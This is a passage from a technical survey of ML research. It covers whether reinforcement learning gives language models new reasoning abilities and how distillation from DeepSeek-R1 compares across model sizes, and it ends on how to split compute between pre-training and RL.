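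The trained models solved almost no problems that their starting models had not. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and testing on 821 others. The table shows scores in percent.

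| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 on new problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 barely changed. After that, pass@1 kept rising quickly on the training problems but gained only 3.2 points on the new ones, while pass@256 on the new ones fell by 4.4. With 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes through the training set, so some of the drop in pass@256 may come from training too many times on too few problems. In a comparison of six reinforcement-learning algorithms on the same data, three of the trained models slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on new problems.

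A loss of variety explains part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues sampled the trained model more randomly, to match the variety of the base model's output, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Training with 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 also helped a little. Adding a small KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from the base model, led to a much lower pass@128.

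The team also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests the base model could have written them itself. But they checked this on only two problems. They limit their conclusion to current methods and leave open whether much more training would change the result.

### Longer training and harder starting points

ProRL (short for prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 project, reported that longer training expands the range of problems a model can solve. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), this expansion appeared on tasks where the base model did poorly, specifically two-dimensional letter puzzles from the Reasoning Gym collection.

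NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes a follow-up that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 3,000 steps in five domains. The method periodically replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with a more recent copy of the policy, so the penalty no longer ties the policy to its starting point. Both pass@1 and pass@k kept improving on tests of mathematics, programming and Reasoning Gym puzzles. The trained model's answers also shared fewer phrases with pre-training text, although new wording is weak evidence of new reasoning.

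ProRL v2 differs from the runs by Yue and colleagues in training length, variety of problems and use of the KL penalty, so the comparison can't show which of these matters. Length alone is unlikely to explain the different results, since pass@256 fell as Yue and colleagues trained longer.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on mathematics for only 200 steps. On most mathematics tests, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But on BoxNet, a Reasoning Gym task that the base model rarely solved, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. Gemma's pass@1024 on BoxNet also rose, even though its pass@1 fell.

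The outcome also depended on the training data and the model. On one programming test, training Qwen on mathematics alone and training it on mathematics and code changed its pass@1024 in opposite directions. On AIME 2025, training on the same mathematics data changed Qwen's and Gemma's scores in opposite directions.

The researchers sorted Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by strategy, using 16 answers per question from the base model and 16 from the trained model. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is much faster.

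Sixteen answers are too few to show that a strategy is new, though. If the base model uses a strategy in 2% of its answers, there is a 72% chance that none of the 16 will include it.

### Combining known skills

Experiments with invented tasks can give clearer evidence, because researchers control what the model knows beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that each change a string of letters, for example by removing repeated characters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct what each function does by having it solve examples with the definitions in view, then fine-tuning it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed.

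In the second stage, the model saw only function names and received a reward for the right output. The team trained it on one group of functions and tested it on the others. After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model applied about 90% of them correctly. If chaining them added no further errors, it would solve about 73% of problems that nest three functions. It scored near zero, so it lacked the ability to chain them.

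Reinforcement learning on problems with two nested functions taught the model to solve some problems with deeper nesting. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on problems with three functions and from 1% to 15% on problems with four, although training had included neither. Pass@k on these problems also rose substantially from near zero. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to the two-function problems, without reinforcement learning, raised accuracy on three-function problems by less than one percentage point.

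The ability also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills and then practiced combining only string functions scored 35% on harder Countdown problems.

Several other experiments support the finding that practice on separate skills is not enough:

- In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often brought accuracy on each above 69%, but the models usually failed when a problem required two of them together.
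- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills does little for combined tasks.
- *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a 4B model and from 58% to 78% for a 30B model. These are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show whether the original models could have solved the same chains with more samples.

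It is less clear whether a model must have seen some combinations before reinforcement learning begins. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested models on chains of small algebra problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five brought large gains if supervised fine-tuning had included chains of two, but none if it had included only single problems, even though the model had the individual skills.

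*Select and Improve* notes that its results are in tension with those of Yuan and colleagues. The difficulty of the training problems may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues trained on chains of two, which are close to what a model with only the single skills can do. In *Select and Improve*, reinforcement learning started on chains of three to five, where such a model may never have earned a reward.

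How a model learns the component skills also seems to matter. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) used Llama 3.2 1B to compare two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning on combined tasks. On familiar kinds of problem, a model that had first imitated complete solutions scored 84%, while one that had first learned the component skills scored 75%. In the hardest setting, which the paper calls zero-shot, the model that had first learned the component skills did better, with 37% against 17%. Testing only on familiar problems would therefore have favored the preparation that generalizes worse.

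Even when training teaches a model to combine skills, some combinations remain difficult. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Models learned trees that split the work evenly before they learned deep, lopsided ones, and stayed unreliable on trees with most of the work on the right-hand side. The models could also solve problems with more numbers and new tree shapes, so they had learned more than a fixed set of solutions.

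*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* gives further evidence that training can do more than reorder answers. The researchers pre-trained a model only on known chains of symbol-rewriting steps, so they knew exactly what its pre-training data contained. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved, even with far more samples.

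### Learning from zero success

Sun and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the model has no successful attempts to reinforce. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about building factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. They invented a text language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so a model was very unlikely to have seen either in pre-training. In one family of puzzles, a factory must accept tapes that contain a given sequence of colors and reject all others. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

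Ordinary GRPO failed, as theory predicts, because every attempt earned zero reward. The team then gave partial credit for each test case that a factory passed, but progress leveled off after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. Continuing from that point, they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly, and the final model solved essentially every test puzzle.

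The number of attempts helps explain how the model learned the task after a long flat stretch. Each step used 768 attempts, so the model made about 346,000 over 450 steps. Even a success rate of 0.01% would produce around 35 complete solutions in that time. Partial credit probably raised the success rate from practically zero to a very small value, which was enough to produce some complete solutions over so many attempts. A developer who had stopped after 400 steps would have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task.

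Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but this depended on the type of puzzle. Puzzles about matching color patterns prepared the model for the target family, while equally difficult puzzles that treated the colors as binary numbers did not. On a harder family of puzzles, the success rate stayed at zero throughout, even with partial credit.

The researchers then tested how far such learning extends by training the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Its success rate on combinations of features it had practiced only separately, such as a moving box with gravity, rose from near zero to 60–70%, a much better result than in *OMEGA*. Sun and colleagues suggest that code is easier to combine because a program can join two existing modules, while a mathematics problem may require a new idea.

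The gains shrank as the simulations got harder, from 70–85% on the basic level to single digits on the hardest. Success stayed near zero on cases that required a different kind of solution, such as special starting positions that make the motion repeat exactly.

### What pass@k measures

The experiments by Yue and colleagues are hard to compare with those on invented tasks, partly because pass@k at large $k$ can measure things other than reasoning, including luck in mathematics. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked one at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts on 64% of problems. Real models don't guess evenly, but the calculation shows that one correct answer in that many attempts can be weak evidence of reasoning.

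Yue and colleagues checked for lucky answers by reading the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that the model could guess without reasoning, the base model had valid solutions for 5 of 6 problems (leaving out one unclear case) and the trained model for 4 of 6. Luck therefore doesn't explain most of the base model's successes, but the AIME sample is very small.

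The base models also caught up in their programming experiments, which is stronger evidence because a program that passes a full set of tests is unlikely to be a lucky guess. However, Cheng, Huang and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues (2026) in which judging whether the reasoning was correct, and not only the final answer, changed which model had the wider coverage.

Benchmark contamination is another concern. If the pre-training text contained the test problems or similar ones, the base model may recall a solution in one of its many samples. Yuan and colleagues suspect that this is one reason base models do so well at large $k$. On MATH-500, for example, Qwen2.5-7B had a pass@256 of 96.2% before reinforcement learning, which could therefore add less than four points. Contamination can explain a high starting score, but it doesn't easily explain why pass@256 on the new competition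 problems fell after reinforcement learning.

It is also debatable whether an ability is useful if it takes a thousand samples to appear. A user who has a way to check answers can generate a thousand and keep the correct one, using a thousand times the compute, but a user without a checker can't tell which answer is correct. Yue and colleagues present pass@k as a measure of potential rather than practical use, and they note that with an astronomically large $k$ even random typing would solve a problem. The claim that trained models stay within the base model's limits is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of samples.

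Greater reliability can create new abilities on longer tasks. Suppose a project requires ten steps in a row, and success on each is independent. If the model succeeds at each step 2% of the time, its chance of finishing is about one in $10^{17}$, too low for any practical amount of sampling to overcome. At 90% per step, the chance is 35%. Training that only made the model more reliable at each step would therefore let it finish a project it previously could not, and a pass@k test on the separate steps would miss this.

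### When training adds abilities

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) make the clearest attempt to reconcile the two sides in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on synthetic word problems, so they knew all the training data. They measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

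Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, and reinforcement learning then used problems from four ranges of difficulty. On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. The base model already solved nearly all of these within 128 attempts, so pass@128 had almost no room to improve. This matches the pattern Yue and colleagues found.

On harder problems, the result depended on the training data. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 by as much as 42 points and also helped on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard. Zhang and colleagues call the range between the model's "edge of competence", and recommend training on problems that the model fails on a single attempt but solves when given many. As the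 model improves, harder problems move into this range.

A second experiment varied how much of the pre-training data came from a second story setting. The data covered the first setting fully but included only the simplest problems, with two operations, from the second. If the second setting made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning could not extend the model's skills to it. At 1%, the trained model could solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations. That 1% was still 100 million of the 10 billion pre-training tokens, and the threshold could be quite different for a larger model or ordinary text.

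Three conditions therefore seem to favor new abilities:

- The base model fails often enough, even with many samples, to leave room for improvement.
- It has the component skills, and the training problems require it to combine them.
- It earns some reward early on, through occasional successes, partial credit or suitable easier problems.

These conditions fit most of the results, including those of Yue and colleagues, who tested many problems that the base models could already solve with enough samples. They also fit the chess experiments by Shen, Li and colleagues. On hard puzzles, training brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before, while pass@16 barely improved for the larger models. But the conditions don't guarantee success, since partial credit failed on the hardest Manufactoria puzzles.

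Much also depends on the base model in these experiments. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes work by Qin and colleagues (2025) that separates mathematical problem solving into planning, execution and checking. Reinforcement learning mainly made the models better at carrying out solutions they already knew how to plan. Weak planning limited their ability to solve unfamiliar problems, a limit called a "coverage wall".

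When a base model lacks the necessary skills, developers can add them through mid-training. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed compute budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning in different proportions, with both stages using problems with 11 to 14 operations. Using 20% of the compute for reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 at that level of difficulty, while using 80% worked better on problems with 15 to 20 operations. On those harder problems, combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. In a separate experiment, rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers raised pass@1 by 4 to 5%.

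## Experiments on teaching small models to reason like large ones

Developers can also give a model missing skills by training it on a stronger model's solutions. The student doesn't need to solve a problem itself first, because the teacher has already solved it. Small models trained this way have come close to large ones in competition mathematics, but they remain further behind on tests that need broad knowledge. Some experiments from 2022 and 2023 suggested that size hardly mattered, while others suggested that copying a stronger model was nearly useless. Much of this apparent conflict came from differences in what they measured.

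### What raters preferred in 2022

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. This seems to show that post-training can make up for a model's smaller size.

The labelers scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7. They also recorded whether it followed the instruction, met any stated constraints, made up facts or contained offensive material. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and only about 18% were for classification or question answering, which have answers that are easy to check. A model could do well by writing fluently and doing what the user asked.

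GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments, while the InstructGPT model of the same size wrote the story. A rater would rightly prefer InstructGPT's answer, but the comparison is little evidence of which model can solve harder problems.

Models built on larger base models scored higher on standard tests. The table shows results when the prompt included worked examples. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene. In SQuAD v2, it answers questions about a passage, and in DROP, it answers questions that require counting or comparing numbers in a passage. F1 measures how much an answer overlaps with the correct one, out of 100.

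| Test | GPT-3 1.3B | InstructGPT 1.3B | GPT-3 175B | InstructGPT 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 | 82.0 |
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 33.3 |

Post-training changed these scores by at most three points, while the larger base model raised them by 10 to 24. So the small model that raters preferred still scored far below GPT-3 on DROP, the closest of the three benchmarks to a test of reasoning.

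Small models also failed at a simple editing task. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could remove offensive words from a sentence by following written feedback. An InstructGPT model with about 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 38.5% for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The largest InstructGPT model scored 35.6%, so instruction training did not help at the largest size.

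### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether a weaker model could acquire ChatGPT's abilities by copying its answers. They gathered nearly 90,000 examples from online posts and public datasets, then fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on them.

About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated around 70% of them as equal or better. But training on more imitation data did not improve scores on tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, and sometimes lowered them. Using a larger base model raised these scores steadily.

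The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT's answer contained a list, the imitation model's answer did too 81% of the time, close to the 83% rate between two ChatGPT answers. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers with little time or expertise could easily miss a confidently stated error, and GPT-4's judgments showed the same trends as theirs.

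Narrow imitation worked better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers modeled on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall. The table shows the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly. ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Imitation data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 17 | 20 |
| broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 factual questions | 22 | 27 |

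Training on the narrow data closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the 7B model and almost two-thirds for the 13B model. Part of the gain may come from learning to answer in a few words, because the test required an exact match. Gudibande and colleagues think fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to draw on knowledge it already has, which would also explain why the larger base model gained more from the same examples.

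"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" concluded that developers of open models should work on better base models instead of collecting more imitation data. Its experiments support that for broad abilities, but they used only supervised fine-tuning on ordinary chat answers, not the long worked solutions that became the usual material for distilling reasoning in 2025.

*LIMA*, also from 2023, argued that because post-training mainly teaches format, about 1,000 well-chosen examples are enough. A later paper, *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, disputed this. Raghavendra, who worked on it, summarizes it together with a second paper, drawing on more than 2,000 fine-tuning runs. According to this summary, a small amount of SFT is enough to teach a model to reason in several steps, though not always correctly. More SFT continues to help, but the gains are small relative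 to the cost of preparing good examples.

The two positions are the same on style but differ on whether a model that has learned the style of a solution can learn much more from further examples. A preference test can't settle that. In the imitation experiments, human ratings leveled off quickly as the data grew, though the models still made many factual errors.

### Reinforcement learning or distillation at 32 billion parameters

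Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, made the most direct comparison of the two ways to teach a smaller model to reason. They had trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, with large-scale reinforcement learning. They then ran two experiments on Qwen2.5-32B-Base, an open base model with 32 billion parameters. In one, they trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science for more than 10,000 steps. In the other, they fine-tuned it on 800,000 examples generated with R1, with no reinforcement learning.

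The table gives the scores in percent. The majority vote takes the most common final answer among several attempts (64 for the two 32B models). MATH-500 is a set of competition problems that are easier than those in AIME, and GPQA Diamond is the hardest part of the graduate-level science test.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, majority vote | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
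| 32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 86.7 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled model scored higher than the model trained with reinforcement learning on every test. On AIME, a single answer from the distilled model was more likely to be right than a majority vote among 64 answers from the other model. Distillation closed 78% of the gap between the reinforcement learning model and R1 on AIME, but only 43% on GPQA Diamond, where factual knowledge of science matters more.

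This advantage fits the theory described earlier. Unlike a pass-or-fail reward, a worked solution gives the student thousands of tokens to learn from and can show it a method it would almost never have tried.

Part of the gap came from the reinforcement-learning methods of early 2025. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists later runs on the same 32B base model. One of them, VAPO, reached 60.4% on AIME 2024, so the original 47.0% was not the base model's limit. VAPO's score is about halfway between that result and the distilled model's 72.6%.

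Distillation can also work with very few examples. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) fine-tuned the same base model on 920 solutions generated by R1 and compared the result with three models trained by reinforcement learning alone. The table shows average accuracy over 32 attempts, except in the pass@8 column. HMMT is another mathematics competition.

| Model | Training problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, pass@8 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
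|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 16.8 | 46.9 | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| SimpleRL | 8,000 | 27.3 | 48.7 | 10.2 | 5.4 |
| ORZ | 57,000 | 41.9 | 65.9 | 33.3 | 20.9 |
| DAPO | 17,000 | 50.6 | 71.3 | 32.9 | 13.8 |
| Distilled from R1 | 920 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 50.0 | 34.6 |

The 920 problems came from past AIME competitions, so they were unusually close to the AIME tests. But the distilled model also had a large lead on HMMT. Its higher pass@8 suggests that it solved a wider range of problems, rather than only becoming more reliable on those the base model already solved often.

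R1's solutions to competition problems average about 12,000 tokens, as mentioned earlier. At that length, 920 solutions would total roughly 11 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with the trillions used in pre-training. The base model probably knew most of the mathematics already and learned from R1 how to work through a long problem. This is close to *LIMA*'s view of post-training, but applied to a strong base model and a narrow subject. The same 920 examples might not do as much for a base model that lacked the mathematics.

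These comparisons leave out the cost of creating the teacher. R1 depended on a very large base model and large-scale reinforcement learning, so a developer who wants to exceed existing models can't do so simply by distilling from one of them. Guo and colleagues recommend distillation as an economical way to improve small models, but think progress beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

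### How results change with the student's size

Guo and colleagues also distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models. GPT-4o, a large model from 2024 without R1's long reasoning, is included for comparison.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
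| Distilled 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 1.5B model scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but only about half as high on LiveCodeBench. On GPQA Diamond, which has four-option questions, it scored 33.8%, which is 16 points below GPT-4o and not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Training on long solutions can therefore help a tiny model beat a much larger one on one kind of problem without matching it on others.

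R1 is a better comparison than GPT-4o for judging the effect of size, because all the distilled models learned from its output. The 1.5B model reached 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 26% on LiveCodeBench, so testing on MATH-500 alone can understate the effect of size. The gap on harder tests is large but narrows as the student model grows.

The 32B student is also not as small relative to R1 as the parameter counts suggest. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the 32B student needs roughly as much arithmetic per token as R1 does. R1 can still store more knowledge in its full set of parameters, which may help explain its larger lead on science questions. The 1.5B and 7B students are a stronger test of whether a small model can reason like a large one.

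Small models can make up some of the difference by producing more answers. A majority vote over 64 answers raised the 7B student's AIME score from 55.5% to 83.3%, above the 79.8% that R1 scored with one answer. If the student's answers were as long as R1's, generating all 64 would take about 12 times as much computation as one answer from R1. Voting also needs final answers that can be compared, so it is less useful for essays or large software projects.

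Reinforcement learning after distillation can improve the student models further. The table shows the AIME 2024 scores that *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists for each distilled model and for the best model produced by training it further.

| Student | After distillation | After further reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28.9 | 43.1 (DeepScaleR) |
| 7B | 55.5 | 69.8 (Skywork-OR1-Math) |
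| 32B | 72.6 | 79.7 (Skywork-OR1-Preview) |

On this test, the further training brought the 7B model level with the distilled 14B model, and the 32B model level with R1, so a small model can still improve after distillation.

These are the best published results, and others have held up less well. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several models trained by reinforcement learning from the distilled 1.5B model. OpenRS had reported gains of 10 to 15% on mathematics tests, but the retest found no statistically significant improvement for OpenRS, Still-3 or Light-R1. II-Thought and FastCurl improved on AIME 2024, but much of the gain did not carry over to AIME 2025, a sign of overfitting to familiar tests. Only DeepScaleR made robust gains across the benchmarks.

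AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so solving one more raises a model's score by 3.3 percentage points. Repeated sampling reduces the noise from the model's random choices, but 30 problems still don't represent mathematics as a whole. A small model that matches a large one on AIME may still lag on other kinds of reasoning.

### When the teacher is too strong

A better teacher does not always produce a better student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured this in pre-training, with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens. For each token of ordinary text, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, rather than learning from written solutions.

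They fitted the student's loss as

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}.$$

Here $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ is the student's parameter count, and $D_S$ is the number of distillation tokens. $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the student would reach through ordinary pre-training on the same number of tokens. The other symbols are positive fitted constants. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through $L_T$, so a small teacher trained for a long time can be as useful as a larger one with the same loss.

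The last factor resembles the pre-training law of Hoffmann and colleagues and shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens. $K$ denotes the factor's value, including the exponent $\gamma'$.

The middle factor depends on how good the teacher is compared with the student. If the teacher is much weaker, the whole second term becomes small and the student's loss approaches the teacher's. If the teacher is much stronger, the middle factor is close to 1, and the law simplifies to

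$$L_S \approx L_T + \frac{K}{L_T^{c_0}}.$$

Lowering the teacher's loss now has two opposing effects. It reduces the first term but increases the second, because a better teacher is harder for the student to match. Setting the derivative with respect to $L_T$ to zero gives the best teacher loss in this simplified case,

$$L_T^* = (c_0K)^{1/(1+c_0)}.$$

Any teacher with a lower loss than this makes the student worse. Larger students and longer training both reduce $K$, which makes better teachers useful. Using the full law, Busbridge and colleagues also found that the optimal teacher loss falls as the student grows.

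They call the problem the capacity gap. In their experiments, the difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's always grew as the teacher improved, and eventually the student could no longer benefit. The gap depends on the two models' sizes and on the student's ability to learn, including how long it trains.

In these experiments, a student model pre-trained directly on text matched or beat one distilled from a teacher, given enough tokens or compute. Below that threshold, which rose with the student's size, distillation was more efficient if the teacher already existed or would have other uses. If a teacher had to be trained for only one student, ordinary pre-training gave a lower loss for the same total compute.

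These results concern loss on web text, so the formula can't predict how well a model will learn from R1's solutions. But a similar mismatch can occur with reasoning. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li et al., 2025) reports that the smallest models tested learned less well from strong teachers' long solutions than from shorter, simpler ones.

This is consistent with the gains that the 1.5B Qwen model made from R1's solutions, because a teacher that is too strong to be the best choice can still be much better than none. Guo and colleagues did not train the 1.5B model on a weaker teacher's solutions for comparison, so its 28.9% on AIME may understate what distillation could achieve at that size.

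### Size and the quality of the base model

Small base models have often also been weak, so it is hard to tell whether their failures come from their size. Early in the DeepSeek-R1 project, Guo and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers got longer, the models tended to repeat themselves and could not use the extra length to reason better. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve, and the team recommended sufficiently large models for reinforcement learning without prior distillation.

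Their own later experiment shows that 7 billion parameters can be enough. They trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics, for about 10,000 updates. It scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, while the ordinary instruction-trained version scored 7.9% and 4.6%. They chose a base model released before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, so its pre-training text contained no solutions from such models and the gain didn't depend on hidden distillation from o1.

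The survey lists 36.7% on AIME 2024 for a reinforcement-learning run on the next version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The training recipes differed, so the base model may not account for the whole increase. Distillation from R1 took the same base model to 55.5%. At this size too, learning from a strong teacher helped more than learning from the model's own successes, but the results rule out a fixed minimum of 32 billion parameters.

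The distilled models give another way to compare size with base-model quality, because Guo and colleagues also used R1's output to train Llama models.

| Distilled model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama 70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

The 14B Qwen model matched on AIME a Llama model five times its size, but the larger model did better on science and programming. Strong mathematical training in the base model can make up for a large difference in size on mathematics, while performance across a wider range of subjects seems to depend more on size. Four models from two families are too few to separate these effects fully, since the families differ in more than their training data.

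A more controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning, SFT, or SFT followed by reinforcement learning at several points during pre-training. Reinforcement learning became effective very early, and on its own it often matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning. On harder problems, reinforcement learning worked better when the pre-training data included suitable material, and this mattered more than model size.

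This also helps explain why reinforcement learning for reasoning became common when it did. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* reports that several sources consider it viable only with base models from about 2024 onward, which it calls a capability floor. If pre-training data matters more than size, the floor may be a minimum level of skill on the task, which a small recent model can meet even though a large older one may not.

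The best counterexample to the idea that post-training requires a base model of some minimum date or size is an experiment that Hugh Zhang published in June 2026. He post-trained the 1.5B version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, until it scored 24% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. A fine-tuned 12B version of GPT-3 scored about the same, so on this task better post-training made up for a more than hundredfold difference in pre-training compute.

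However, some of Zhang's training data came from a newer model's solutions, so GPT-2 had help in this comparison that GPT-3 did not. The result shows what a weak base model can learn from a good teacher, but it is weaker evidence of what GPT-2 could have discovered through reinforcement learning alone. The final score is also low by later standards. The 7B Qwen model that Morris and colleagues used scored 76% on the same test before they trained it.

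Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, also dispute the view that small models inherently lack robust reasoning. They post-trained their 1.5B model, VibeThinker, with a method that deliberately increases the variety of its answers, which counters the loss of variety that ordinary reinforcement learning tends to cause. A small model can therefore fall short because of its training method as well as its size, so one method's failure doesn't establish a limit for all methods.

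## Experiments on dividing a fixed compute budget

Developers who want a model to reason better can pre-train a stronger base model or give the one they have more reinforcement learning (RL). With a fixed compute budget, more RL means less pre-training. Most of the experiments described so far vary one stage and hold the other fixed, so they are weak evidence about the best split. The most direct evidence comes from small chess-playing models, for which the best RL share was roughly a fifth to a quarter of the compute.

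### Lower returns still justify some spending

Suppose the final score $S$ depends on pre-training compute $C_{\text{pre}}$ and RL compute $C_{\text{RL}}$ as

$$S = a\log_{10} C_{\text{pre}} + b\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}}, \qquad C_{\text{pre}} + C_{\text{RL}} = C.$$

A tenfold increase in pre-training compute adds $a$ points, and a tenfold increase in RL compute adds $b$. Moving a little compute from pre-training to RL loses points in proportion to $a/C_{\text{pre}}$ and gains them in proportion to $b/C_{\text{RL}}$. At the best split the loss equals the gain, so

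$$\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C} = \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If a tenfold increase in RL compute helps only a third as much as the same increase in pre-training compute, the developer should still give RL 25% of the budget.

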